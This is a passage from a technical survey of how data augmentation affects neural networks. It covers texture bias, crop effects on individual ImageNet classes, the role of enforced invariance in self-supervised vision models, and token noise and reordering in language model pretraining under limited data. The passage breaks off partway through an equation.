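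Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and only 22.1% for a ResNet-50.

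To break the link between texture and label, the researchers redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outline of a lemur mostly survives, but brushstrokes unrelated to lemurs replace its fur. Each photograph got one restyled version, so the new training set was the same size as the original. The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained on different sets. Corruption error summarises the mistakes on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better. The detection score is out of 100.

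| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Restyled | 60.18% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.72% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Training on the restyled images raised the shape bias from 22% to 81%. The number of images did not change, so this is strong evidence that the distribution of the training images determines which cues a network uses. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 16 points, in line with the static control on CIFAR-10.

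The evidence on robustness is less clear. The network trained only on restyled images made fewer mistakes than the ordinary one under random noise but more on blurred or brightened images, and its overall corruption error was slightly worse. The large improvement came from training on both restyled and original images, which doubles the number of images. The small gain in ordinary accuracy, from 76.13% to 76.72%, came after a long extra phase of training. Geirhos and colleagues also started all these runs from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because that worked better, so even the network then trained only on restyled images had seen the original photographs.

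The preference for shape is easy to reverse. According to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), the network trained on restyled images went from an 81% shape bias to a 79.7% texture bias after further training on ordinary ImageNet, which is about the texture bias of a standard ResNet-50.

### Crops and colour distortion

Networks do not seem to have a built-in preference for texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted and found that they learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. The preference for texture must therefore come largely from ImageNet and the way engineers process it.

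Random cropping is part of the reason networks rely on texture. The standard version cuts out a region covering 8% to 100% of the image and enlarges it. A small crop of a dog may show fur but no outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. A ResNet-50 trained with random crops had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 28.4% for one trained on fixed central crops, though the network trained with random crops was more accurate (76.6% compared with 70.7%). Three other networks showed the same pattern.

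Other augmentations raised the shape bias. Each row of the table adds to the row above it, and the last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Augmentation | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
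| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Random crops and colour distortion both supply a practically unlimited number of distinct inputs, yet they move the shape bias in opposite directions. Colour distortion changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.3 points but improved accuracy on sketches by almost six. A high shape bias is not better for every purpose. The last three steps lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by nearly five points and barely improved it on sketches. Hermann and colleagues point out that ImageNet has many breeds of dog with similar shapes, so a network may need texture to tell them apart.

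### How rare features become learnable

Crops and colour distortion change how useful a cue is. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) shows that augmentation can also change how quickly a network learns a cue. If nearly all the cows in a training set face right, a network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise each of the few left-facing ones by some accidental detail of its photograph.

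In their model, an input is a set of patches. One patch contains a useful feature, such as a cow facing left, and another contains strong random noise that is unique to that example. The network can fit the example by learning the feature or by memorising the noise. Early in training, the network's response g to a feature grows approximately as

dg/dt = ρ·g^(q−1),

where ρ is the share of training examples that contain the feature and q, which is at least 3, depends on the network's activation function. The response to one example's noise follows the same equation, after rescaling, with σ^q/n in place of ρ. Here σ is the size of the noise relative to the feature and n is the number of examples. Whichever has the larger rate gets there first. Once the network fits an example, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the slower route stays unlearned.

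For example, if 99% of 10,000 cows face right and σ^q is 1,000, the rates are 0.99 for right-facing cows, 0.1 for the noise and 0.01 for left-facing cows. The network therefore memorises the 100 left-facing examples. The table shows what different ways of enlarging the set would do, ignoring constant factors.

| Training set | Examples | Rate for left-facing cows | Rate for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
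| Original | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Every example twice | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 new cows, 99% facing right | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Every example and its mirror image | 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Only mirroring lets the network learn left-facing cows before it memorises them. Collecting more photographs in the old proportions would work, but only with more than 100,000 of them. So the number of examples matters in this model, but three training sets of the same size, 20,000 examples, lead to quite different results.

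The theorems confirm the calculation for a small two-layer network. Without augmentation, the network fits the whole training set but does little better than guess on new examples with rare features, so its overall error is at least about half the share of examples that have those features. With an augmentation that makes all the features equally common, the error is close to zero. The proof assumes that inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, and that the augmentation changes the noise so much that a copy's noise looks new. It covers only the moment when the network first fits all its training data, so the network might still learn the rare features with longer training.

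Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to the upper half of some cat pictures and the lower half of some dog pictures, then tested the trained model on pictures without the row. Shifting the row by up to two pixels each time a picture was used in training raised test accuracy, although no other pixel changed. Accuracy rose even when the rows stayed in separate halves, so that their position still indicated the animal. Augmentation can therefore weaken the effect of a misleading cue by making it harder to learn, even when the cue still predicts the label.

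Another experiment added genuine examples to a balanced artificial dataset, but all the added examples had the useful feature in the same place. Test accuracy stayed the same or fell unless the noise was very strong. So more independent examples can fail to improve accuracy if they repeat what is already common.

The remaining experiment is also good evidence that augmentation helps by adding examples. Shen and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 training set at 50,000 images but replaced some of them with fixed augmented copies of the others. A ResNet-20 trained on 25,000 photographs and one augmented copy of each did nearly as well as one trained on 50,000 photographs. They argue that a single copy can hardly teach invariance, so the copies must help by making important features easier to learn. But we would also expect this result if a cropped or mirrored photograph were almost as useful for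 training as a new one.

### Classes that get worse

An augmentation policy that strengthens some features can weaken others that a class depends on. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with increasingly strong random cropping, using 20 networks for each setting. Average accuracy rose as the smallest allowed crop shrank from the whole picture to 8% of it, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

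Such losses affect a minority of classes. In a statistical test at the 99% level, crops failed to raise accuracy for 2.6% of classes, when chance alone would produce at most about 1%. The figure was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, both newer types of network. An earlier comparison, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021), simply counted the classes on which a ResNet-18 did worse with crops and found 12.3%, with losses of up to 22 points.

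The harm can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun froze the ImageNet networks and trained a simple classifier on top of them to recognise 10,000 species of plants and animals. Adding random crops during ImageNet training cut accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

The first suspected cause of the uneven effects was that the same crop preserves the label for some classes and not for others. Tests on six pretrained networks supported this: some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was missing. But withholding random crops from the classes that suffered did not restore their accuracy. Weight decay, which does not alter the images, also hurt some classes while helping others. This suggests that uneven effects are a general feature of regularisation.

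### Ambiguous labels and overlapping classes

Part of the accuracy loss is an artefact of ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one official label, though it may show several objects or fit two classes equally well. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the analysis with newer labels that list every plausible answer for each test photograph. For the 50 classes that had lost most, the average loss shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. Under the new labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest crops.

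The researchers then sorted the confusions that remained or grew among the worst-affected classes into four types. About 53% were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between practically identical classes ("sunglass" and "sunglasses"), where the crops only change which of two correct answers the network gives. The last 10%, which are the hardest to excuse, were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

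Crops cause the real losses in accuracy by making the training images of different classes overlap. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". If training contains 100 pictures of wheels labelled "wheel" and 150 such crops labelled "car", the best prediction for a picture of a wheel is "car", with 60% probability. With ten times as many of each, the probability would still be 60%.

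Withholding crops from the "wheel" class does not help because the misleading images come from the "car" class, so the policy has to change for "car". Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used milder crops for the 50 classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as crops got stronger. The table compares this remedy with three other policies for a ResNet-50.

| Policy | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
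|---|---|---|---|
| Crops down to 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Crops down to 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder crops for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The remedy recovered nearly half of the loss while lowering average accuracy by only 0.1 points, and withholding crops from the harmed classes made things much worse. Changing the crops of just ten classes raised a vision transformer's accuracy on the worst-affected classes by about three points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes another training method, which reduced how much accuracy differences between classes widened on five datasets.

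An invariance account predicts losses of this kind. If a policy teaches a network to give part of an object the same label as the whole, the network will struggle with any class that consists of that part. A policy that removes colour will likewise make it harder to distinguish two classes that differ mainly in colour. Kirichenko and colleagues found that RandAugment and colour distortion often led networks to confuse classes that differ in colour or texture. The number of examples gives no reason to expect this, because every photograph yields equally many copies. It could explain why some classes gain less than others, but not why a class ends up with lower accuracy than it had without crops.

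The number of training images still plays some part. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training images than the rest, 21% were among the worst affected, compared with at most 10% of all classes. When two classes overlap, the one with fewer images is likely to lose accuracy.

### Whether augmentations match real photographs

If augmentation worked by teaching a network how real pictures vary, the best transformations would make one photograph of a class look more like another. Bouchacourt and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by taking pairs of photographs from the same class, transforming one of them, and checking whether a network trained without augmentation then responded to the two more similarly.

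No transformation brought pairs closer together in every class. Picking the best one for each class separately raised similarity by 3.4% on average. The best transformation changed the photograph's appearance, such as its colour or brightness, in 78% of cases and its geometry in 22%. For 64% of classes, no geometric transformation did better than leaving the photograph unchanged. Related classes tended to share transformations. Rotation, for example, suited fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position.

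Standard training applies the same crops and mirroring to every class, so it matches this variation poorly, but it still works well. Random crops raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%. Random shifts alone raised it to 69.1%, even though convolutional networks are designed to tolerate shifts. Choosing augmentations separately for each class brought no significant gain.

A limitation of the measure may explain part of this. If a network already ignores a transformation, applying it cannot bring two photographs closer together. Training on unaugmented photographs had already made these networks fairly tolerant of shifts, so the measure probably understates how much real objects vary in position. By a separate measure, most of the networks' invariance came from the photographs themselves. Standard augmentation added a little tolerance of shifts and almost no tolerance of changes in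 size.

### What happens to the responses inside a network

Networks trained with different augmentations can have almost the same accuracy and still process images differently. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded the activations in their hidden layers for 10,000 unaltered test images. Each network thus gives a cloud of 10,000 points, one per image. To compare two clouds, the researchers centre them, scale them to the same size and rotate one to match the other as closely as possible. The distance between them is

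ρ = arccos( max_O Tr(ZⱼᵀZᵢO) ),

where Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the centred and scaled clouds and O is any rotation or reflection. It is zero if the clouds have the same shape.

Stronger augmentation moved the cloud steadily further from that of a network trained without augmentation, in a direction that depended on the transformation. The directions for eight augmentations, including rotation, cropping, noise and greyscale, were about 60 to 81 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space of about a million dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the augmentations changed the networks in mostly different ways, with some overlap. The test images were all unaltered, so unfamiliar images alone do not explain the differences.

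When He, Williams and Harvey averaged the predictions of networks trained with two different augmentations, accuracy tended to rise more for pairs with wider angles. They also found that weak augmentation changes a network no more than a new random seed does. When they added noise to a patch of each image, they could distinguish its effect from that of the seed only once the noise strength reached about 0.2. The angles measure how much networks differ but not which features they use, so they can't be used to tell whether a policy favours texture or shape.

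*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures invariance inside a network more directly. It compares a layer's activations for an image with those for a slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled version, and finds the spatial patterns in the two sets of activations that correlate best. The equivariance score is the average of these correlations, which is high if the layer keeps the information in any linearly recoverable form. The invariance score also requires the matched patterns to be in the same positions. Both scores are close to 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for random ones.

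In the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, invariance was about 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without it. Equivariance in the deeper layers was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. Some increase was expected, because the augmentation used the same kinds of transformation as the test. The rise in both scores is more surprising, because it means the network became more tolerant of rotation while keeping more information about the rotated image. Even with augmentation, invariance was far from complete.

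These scores also do not show whether the higher invariance caused better accuracy, since the augmented network also saw many more distinct inputs. The increase in invariance is larger than the slight one Bouchacourt and colleagues found on ImageNet. The two measures differ, but the datasets may matter too, because ImageNet already shows objects in many positions and sizes, and CIFAR-100 has far fewer images to learn invariance from.

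## Self-supervised image models trained without enforced invariance

Self-supervised training makes it easier to separate the effect of learned invariance from the effect of training on a larger number of distinct inputs. This is because the training objective explicitly penalises a model for not being invariant, and researchers can remove part of that penalty while keeping the augmented images.

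### Matching two views of one image

Self-supervised training uses images without labels. In the version called joint embedding, a program makes two augmented copies of each image, known as views, and trains a network f to give similar outputs for both. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, write a simple form of this as minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ |f(T₁(xᵢ)) − f(T₂(xᵢ))|² ],

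where T₁ and T₂ are separate random draws from the augmentation policy. A network that gave the same output for every image would match all its views perfectly and be useless, a failure known as collapse. To prevent this, the outputs must also satisfy a condition. Averaged over all views, the square of each number in the output must be 1, and the product of any two different numbers must be 0.

The loss is zero only if the output ignores the transformations, so *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes most modern methods of this kind as enforcing invariance. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour changes a network could match them by colour alone and learn nothing about objects. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm that such changes were essential. On ImageNet, removing every augmentation except randomly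 sized crops lowered the accuracy of two well-known methods, SimCLR and BYOL, by 27.6 and 13.1 points.

### Four ways of making the views

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested this belief on DINOv2, Meta's self-supervised method, in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. DINOv2 trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, whose parameters are a moving average of the student's. It takes two large crops and eight small ones from each image, and trains the student's output for one crop to match the teacher's output for another. In a second task, the student sees a crop with some patches hidden and has to reproduce the teacher's outputs for those patches.

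The researchers compared four ways of making the views. "Photometric changes" here means random changes of colour, greyscale, blur, solarisation (inverting the bright pixels) and mirroring, though mirroring isn't strictly photometric.

| Setting | Crops | Photometric changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Random position and zoom | Drawn separately for each view |
| Shared | Random position and zoom | Drawn once per image and applied to all its views |
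| Crop and resize | Random position and zoom | None |
| Crop | Random position, fixed zoom | None |

In the Original setting, one view of a dog might be greenish and another grey, and the network has to give both the same output. In the Shared setting, all the views are greenish one time and all grey another. The network still trains on dogs in many colours, but the loss never compares a greenish view with a grey one. Shared therefore keeps the extra variety but removes the penalty for responding to colour.

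### Accuracy with more images and longer training

Moutakanni and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images), ImageNet-22k (about 14 million) and LVD-142M (142 million). They measured accuracy with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the outputs of the frozen network. With a vision transformer of about 300 million parameters (ViT-L), Shared scored 1.3 points below Original on ImageNet after training on the smallest dataset, 1.0 below on the middle one and 0.4 below on the largest. Shared and Original both exceeded 80% even on the smallest dataset, where Crop and resize reached 78.7%.

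The paper contrasts the small loss under Shared with SimCLR's loss of 27.6 points, but SimCLR's loss came from removing the photometric changes altogether. The matching figure for DINOv2 is the gap between the Original and Crop and resize settings, which was more than two points on ImageNet-1k, still far smaller than SimCLR's loss.

The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on LVD-142M, with and without the hidden-patch task. The species test uses iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

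| Setting | ImageNet, hidden patches | ImageNet, none hidden | Species, hidden patches | Species, none hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 84.0% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
| Shared | 84.0% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Crop and resize | 83.5% | 82.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Crop | 83.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |

The difference between "Crop and resize" and "Shared" is the benefit of more varied images, and the difference between "Shared" and "Original" is the benefit of enforced invariance. On the species test, variety added at least 2.5 points and enforcement at most 0.6. On ImageNet, the two benefits were about equal with hidden patches. Without hidden patches, variety added nothing and enforcement added 1.4 points, the opposite of the paper's general conclusion. The accuracies are given without margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

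Longer training helped Original and Shared on every dataset. It helped the two settings without photometric changes only on the larger datasets. On ImageNet-1k it made them worse, which Moutakanni and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Larger networks also depended more on the photometric changes. The gap between Original and the better of the two settings without those changes was 0.6 points for the two smallest networks, 1.1 for ViT-L and 1.5 for the even larger ViT-H.

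Part of the trend with dataset size may come from the training settings. Networks trained on ImageNet-1k ran for 100 epochs and those trained on the larger datasets for 500, and the learning rate and other settings also differed. On ImageNet-1k, Crop and resize scored 49.6% with the settings meant for the larger datasets and 78.7% with those meant for ImageNet-1k. Changing only the learning rate raised the lower score to 74.2%. A researcher who tried only the settings for the larger datasets might have concluded that joint embedding cannot work without photometric changes.

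### What "size" means in this argument

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that enforcing invariance matters less than artificially increasing the dataset's "size and distribution". The increase can't be in the number of independent photographs, which is the same in all four settings.

It also cannot mean only the number of distinct inputs. An epoch in this study is always 1,250 steps, so training for 100 epochs with batches of 2,048 uses each ImageNet-1k image about 200 times, with ten crops each time. Crops of random position and zoom almost never repeat exactly, so the network receives about 2.5 billion distinct inputs with or without photometric changes. Shared still did better than Crop and resize on ImageNet-1k.

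"Size" makes most sense as the number of real photographs that the extra variety can replace. A network that trains on each photograph 200 times can memorise its colours, and changing them makes this harder. A 500-epoch run on LVD-142M with the same batch size would use each photograph only about nine times, and the collection already covers a wide range of colours and lighting. Augmentation therefore has less to add, just as its exchange rate falls on larger sets of labelled photographs. The paper doesn't calculate how many photographs the changes replace, however.

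This result seriously weakens the view that self-supervised networks learn mainly by matching differently coloured views. If they did, Shared should have failed badly. The result does less to weaken the view that invariance is useful, because Shared networks became partly invariant anyway. The researchers compared the outputs for 16 augmented copies of each of 100 images using cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction. The average was 0.69 for Original, 0.64 for Shared, 0.58 for Crop and resize and 0.56 for Crop. Seeing images in many colours produced about half of Original's extra invariance over Crop and resize, without any penalty to enforce it.

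Enforced invariance can also hurt performance. Moutakanni and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet-22k on two sets of satellite images and four of chest X-rays. Shared beat Original on five of the six, by up to 2.3 points. Both were trained with the same kinds of photometric change, so Original probably did worse because it had learned to ignore differences in brightness or colour that matter in these images.

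### Crops still have to match

All four settings still penalise the network for giving different outputs for different crops of the same image. The output for a small crop of a dog's ear has to match the output for a large crop of the whole dog, so the network is trained to ignore position and to infer the whole from a part. The Shared setting removes only the enforced invariance to photometric changes.

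Later work suggests that matching different crops is the more important part. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, trained ViT-L networks on ImageNet-1k with variations of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They scored each network by how often it matched a point on one object, such as a cat's left ear, to the same point on another object of the same kind.

Training on two large crops of each image gave a score of 31.2. When both views showed the same crop and differed only in photometric changes, the score fell to 20.1. Pairing crops from different images of the same class gave 7.3. Adding eight small crops to the two large ones raised the score only to 32.0, but raised classification accuracy from 72.4% to 79.1%. The hidden-patch task raised the score to 42.5 when combined with crop matching, but gave only 6.8 by itself. Sunagad and colleagues kept the photometric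 changes in every run because they consider them necessary on datasets of this size, so their results don't show whether crops would be enough without photometric changes.

In *Masked Swingers*, Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the Shared test with a different method. Their network receives two views of an image with most patches hidden and has to reconstruct the missing pixels. It also condenses each view into a single summary vector, which it uses to reconstruct the other view. The researchers measured ImageNet accuracy by classifying each image from the labels of the images with the most similar summaries. When both views had exactly the same augmentation and differed only in which patches were hidden, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 12.1% in one version of the method and by about 28 percentage points in another.

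This is compatible with the DINOv2 result, because the views in the Shared setting still showed different crops. With identical crops, the summary can help the reconstruction by recording exact colours and positions, which are of little use for identifying the object. The network still retained some information about the object's identity. After further training on labelled images, the version that had lost 28 points reached 82.0%, the best result among the networks trained for the same number of epochs. Here the separate augmentations mainly determined how easily the object's identity could be read from the summary.

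### Labels enforce invariance too

Moutakanni and colleagues also conclude that augmentation plays the same role in supervised and self-supervised learning, but their experiments include no supervised training. A supervised network can't easily be trained in the Shared way, because a greenish dog and a grey dog are both labelled "dog". The loss therefore pushes the network towards the same answer for both, even if they appear in different epochs. Under Shared, the teacher's output for the greenish dog can differ from its output for the grey one. The DINOv2 experiment therefore doesn't show how much supervised augmentation would achieve without invariance.

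Labels also supply information that self-supervised training lacks. Van Assel and colleagues prove that a supervised linear model will learn to ignore irrelevant features if it has enough examples, whatever the augmentation. Even with unlimited data, a self-supervised linear model will do so only if the augmentations vary those features by at least a minimum amount.

For example, suppose an image consists of two uncorrelated numbers, shape with variance 1 and lighting with variance 4, and a linear network can keep only one of them. Under the matching loss, the best network keeps the number with the larger value of

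v/(v + a),

where v is the number's variance across images and a is the variance that augmentation adds to it. If augmentation adds 0.5 to both, shape scores 0.67 and lighting 0.89, so the network keeps the lighting. More images would not change these values. Shape wins only if augmentation adds more than 2 to the variance of the lighting. A supervised model whose labels depended on shape alone would need only enough examples to learn to ignore the lighting.

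This theory seems to conflict with the finding that photometric changes matter less as datasets grow. The two are compatible if random crops already vary enough of the irrelevant features in photographs, but nobody knows whether they do. The theorems also cover only linear models, which can't form the more complex features that deep networks use.

### What newer models use

*Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) accepts the conclusion of *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations* and expects its own method to do best without hand-designed augmentations if the dataset is large enough. However, the larger models that followed still match crops. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters on 1,689 million images, using two large crops, eight small ones and hidden patches. Their main training run lasted a million steps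 with batches of 4,096, so it used most images only about twice. At that rate, memorising individual photographs should be much less of a problem, so matching crops presumably does something other than enlarge the dataset.

The strongest evidence against dropping photometric changes comes from *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the DINOv2 study. Its method, JEM, matches each patch of an image with the same patch in another view. Removing photometric changes when training a ViT-L on ImageNet-22k lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 82.8% to 74.8%, and its score for labelling every pixel of a scene from 48.1 to 31.4 out of 100. On the same dataset, DINOv2 had reached 84.0% with the Crop setting.

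Seitzer and colleagues suggest that photometric changes stop the network from matching patches by their exact pixel values. That shortcut is probably easier to use when the loss compares the same small patch in two views than when it compares summaries of two different crops. JEM's runs were also shorter (250,000 steps, versus 625,000 for DINOv2), and Moutakanni and colleagues found that photometric changes help more in shorter runs. The comparison removed the changes instead of applying the same changes to both views, so it can't separate the benefit of enforced invariance from that of more varied images.

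## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

When language models train on the same text many times, they can benefit from having words replaced with random ones, even though this usually destroys the meaning of a sentence. Most augmentations of photographs, by contrast, leave the subject recognisable.

A language model learns to predict each token in a text, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 4.0 is equivalent to choosing among about 55 equally likely tokens, since e⁴ is about 55.

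Text provides its own labels, so developers could collect more of it and train on each document once. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. But computing power is now growing faster than the supply of good text, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, cite a projection that the supply will be largely used up within a few years. Developers can instead repeat the text, but a model that keeps seeing the same passages eventually memorises them, and its loss on new text rises while its loss on the training text keeps falling.

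### What repetition alone buys

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, valued repeated text much as Geiping and colleagues valued augmented images. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for one to 16 epochs. For each model size, they also measured how the loss falls with the amount of fresh text the model reads once. If a run uses D tokens in total, U of them different, and U_eq fresh tokens would give the same loss, then a repeated token is worth

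η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

fresh ones. Suppose four epochs over 1 billion tokens match one epoch over 3.4 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens then did the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.8.

In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. Further repetition eventually raised the loss on new text. When trained on 1 billion different tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss on new text after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after about four.

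How the repeats are arranged matters as well as their number. Repeating each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, although the model saw every token equally often. The kind of text also matters. After 16 epochs, the loss of a model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest value, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text can largely replace new mathematical text, but that the loss rises when repeats replace new code or medical text.

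Chai and Xiong also tried splitting the same text into tokens differently each time, so that "training" might become "train" and "ing" or "tra" and "ining". This raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch and 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and 0.154 after 16. The new splits helped only when the model would otherwise have overfitted the text.

### Random words, reversed sentences and later targets

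Chen and colleagues tested stronger alterations. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about one-fortieth of what the rule of thumb recommends. Runs lasted 100 epochs, or longer if the loss on new text had not yet started to rise. They altered only the training text and tested on unaltered text.

Token noise replaces some of the tokens the model reads with blanks or random tokens from the vocabulary. For example, if the original sentence is "the dog chased the cat up the tree", the model might read "the dog invoice the cat up the tree". It still has to predict "chased" after "the dog", and then "the" after "the dog invoice".

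Reordering changes the sequence in which the model reads the words. In right-to-left prediction, "the dog chased the cat up the tree" becomes "tree the up cat the chased dog the". Infilling moves a piece from the middle to the end, giving "the dog up the tree chased the cat", so the model predicts that piece after seeing the text on both sides of it. Markers in the text indicate the direction and the start of each piece.

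The third method changes the target, the token the model has to predict. After "the dog", the target might be "the", two places ahead, or "cat", three places ahead, and a marker gives the distance. Chen and colleagues drew distances of one to five places at random, either with equal probability or with a probability that fell sharply as the distance grew. Under the second rule, the target is the next token in about 64% of passages and the token five places ahead in about 1%.

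| Training text | Lowest loss on new text | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% of tokens blanked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 5% of tokens replaced at random | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% of tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 3.865 | 44 |
| Half the passages reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| Half the passages rearranged for infilling | 3.947 | 16 |
| Targets up to five ahead, equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
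| Targets up to five ahead, mostly the next token | 3.870 | 60 |
| 15% replaced, later targets | 3.995 | 44 |
| Reversal, later targets | 3.841 | 44 |
| 5% replaced, reversal, later targets | 3.805 | 68 |

In the last three rows, "later targets" means the version where the target is mostly the next token. Randomly replacing 15% of tokens was the best single method. Chen and colleagues suggest that it works better than blanking because the model has to work out from the context that a word is wrong, whereas a blank is obvious. The best combination reduced the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among about 55 equally likely tokens to about 45.

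Replacing 15% of tokens and using later targets each helped, but combining them gained almost nothing, probably because wrong words spoil the context needed to predict several tokens ahead. The two methods combined well when only 5% of tokens were replaced. With the learning rate lowered at the end of training, unaltered text did worst, at 4.000, and the three-way combination did best, at 3.792. On five tests of reasoning and common sense, the baseline averaged 41.0% and the augmented models 41.2% to 43.3%. These differences mean little for such a small model.

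The number of distinct inputs does not predict these results. Reversal gave a lower loss than infilling, although it produces only two versions of a passage and infilling cuts the passage at new random points each time. The two rules for later targets supply the same five versions of each passage and differ only in how often each appears, as with the 60-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images, yet one rule lowered the loss by 0.145 and the other did not lower it.

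Chen and colleagues used fairly weak weight decay, so their baseline may have been easy to beat. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens. Much stronger weight decay, with the other settings retuned, cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Adding a second loss, computed on passages with random blanks, lowered the loss by a further 0.006 for their smallest model and 0.03 for their largest. They estimate that the blanks helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much unique text. Stronger weight decay might therefore provide part of the gain from random words without altering the text.

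### Separating the benefit from the cost

A lower loss can mean that a model has learned more about language or only that it has overfitted less. To distinguish the two, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, generated text whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. Each token in it depends only on the previous one, with known probabilities. The entropy rate H is the average unpredictability of the next token, and no model can have a lower expected loss on new text from that source. If the next token were always one of two equally likely tokens, H would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

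They write the loss at the end of training as

final loss = H + approximation + estimation + memorisation.

The approximation term is the loss above H that remains even with abundant text. The estimation term is the additional loss, at the best point of a run, that comes from having little text. The memorisation term is the rise in loss from that best point to the end of the run.

Random replacement has a cost because the model can't be sure that the token it has just read is genuine. Its best prediction is a mixture,

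Q = αP + (1 − α)π,

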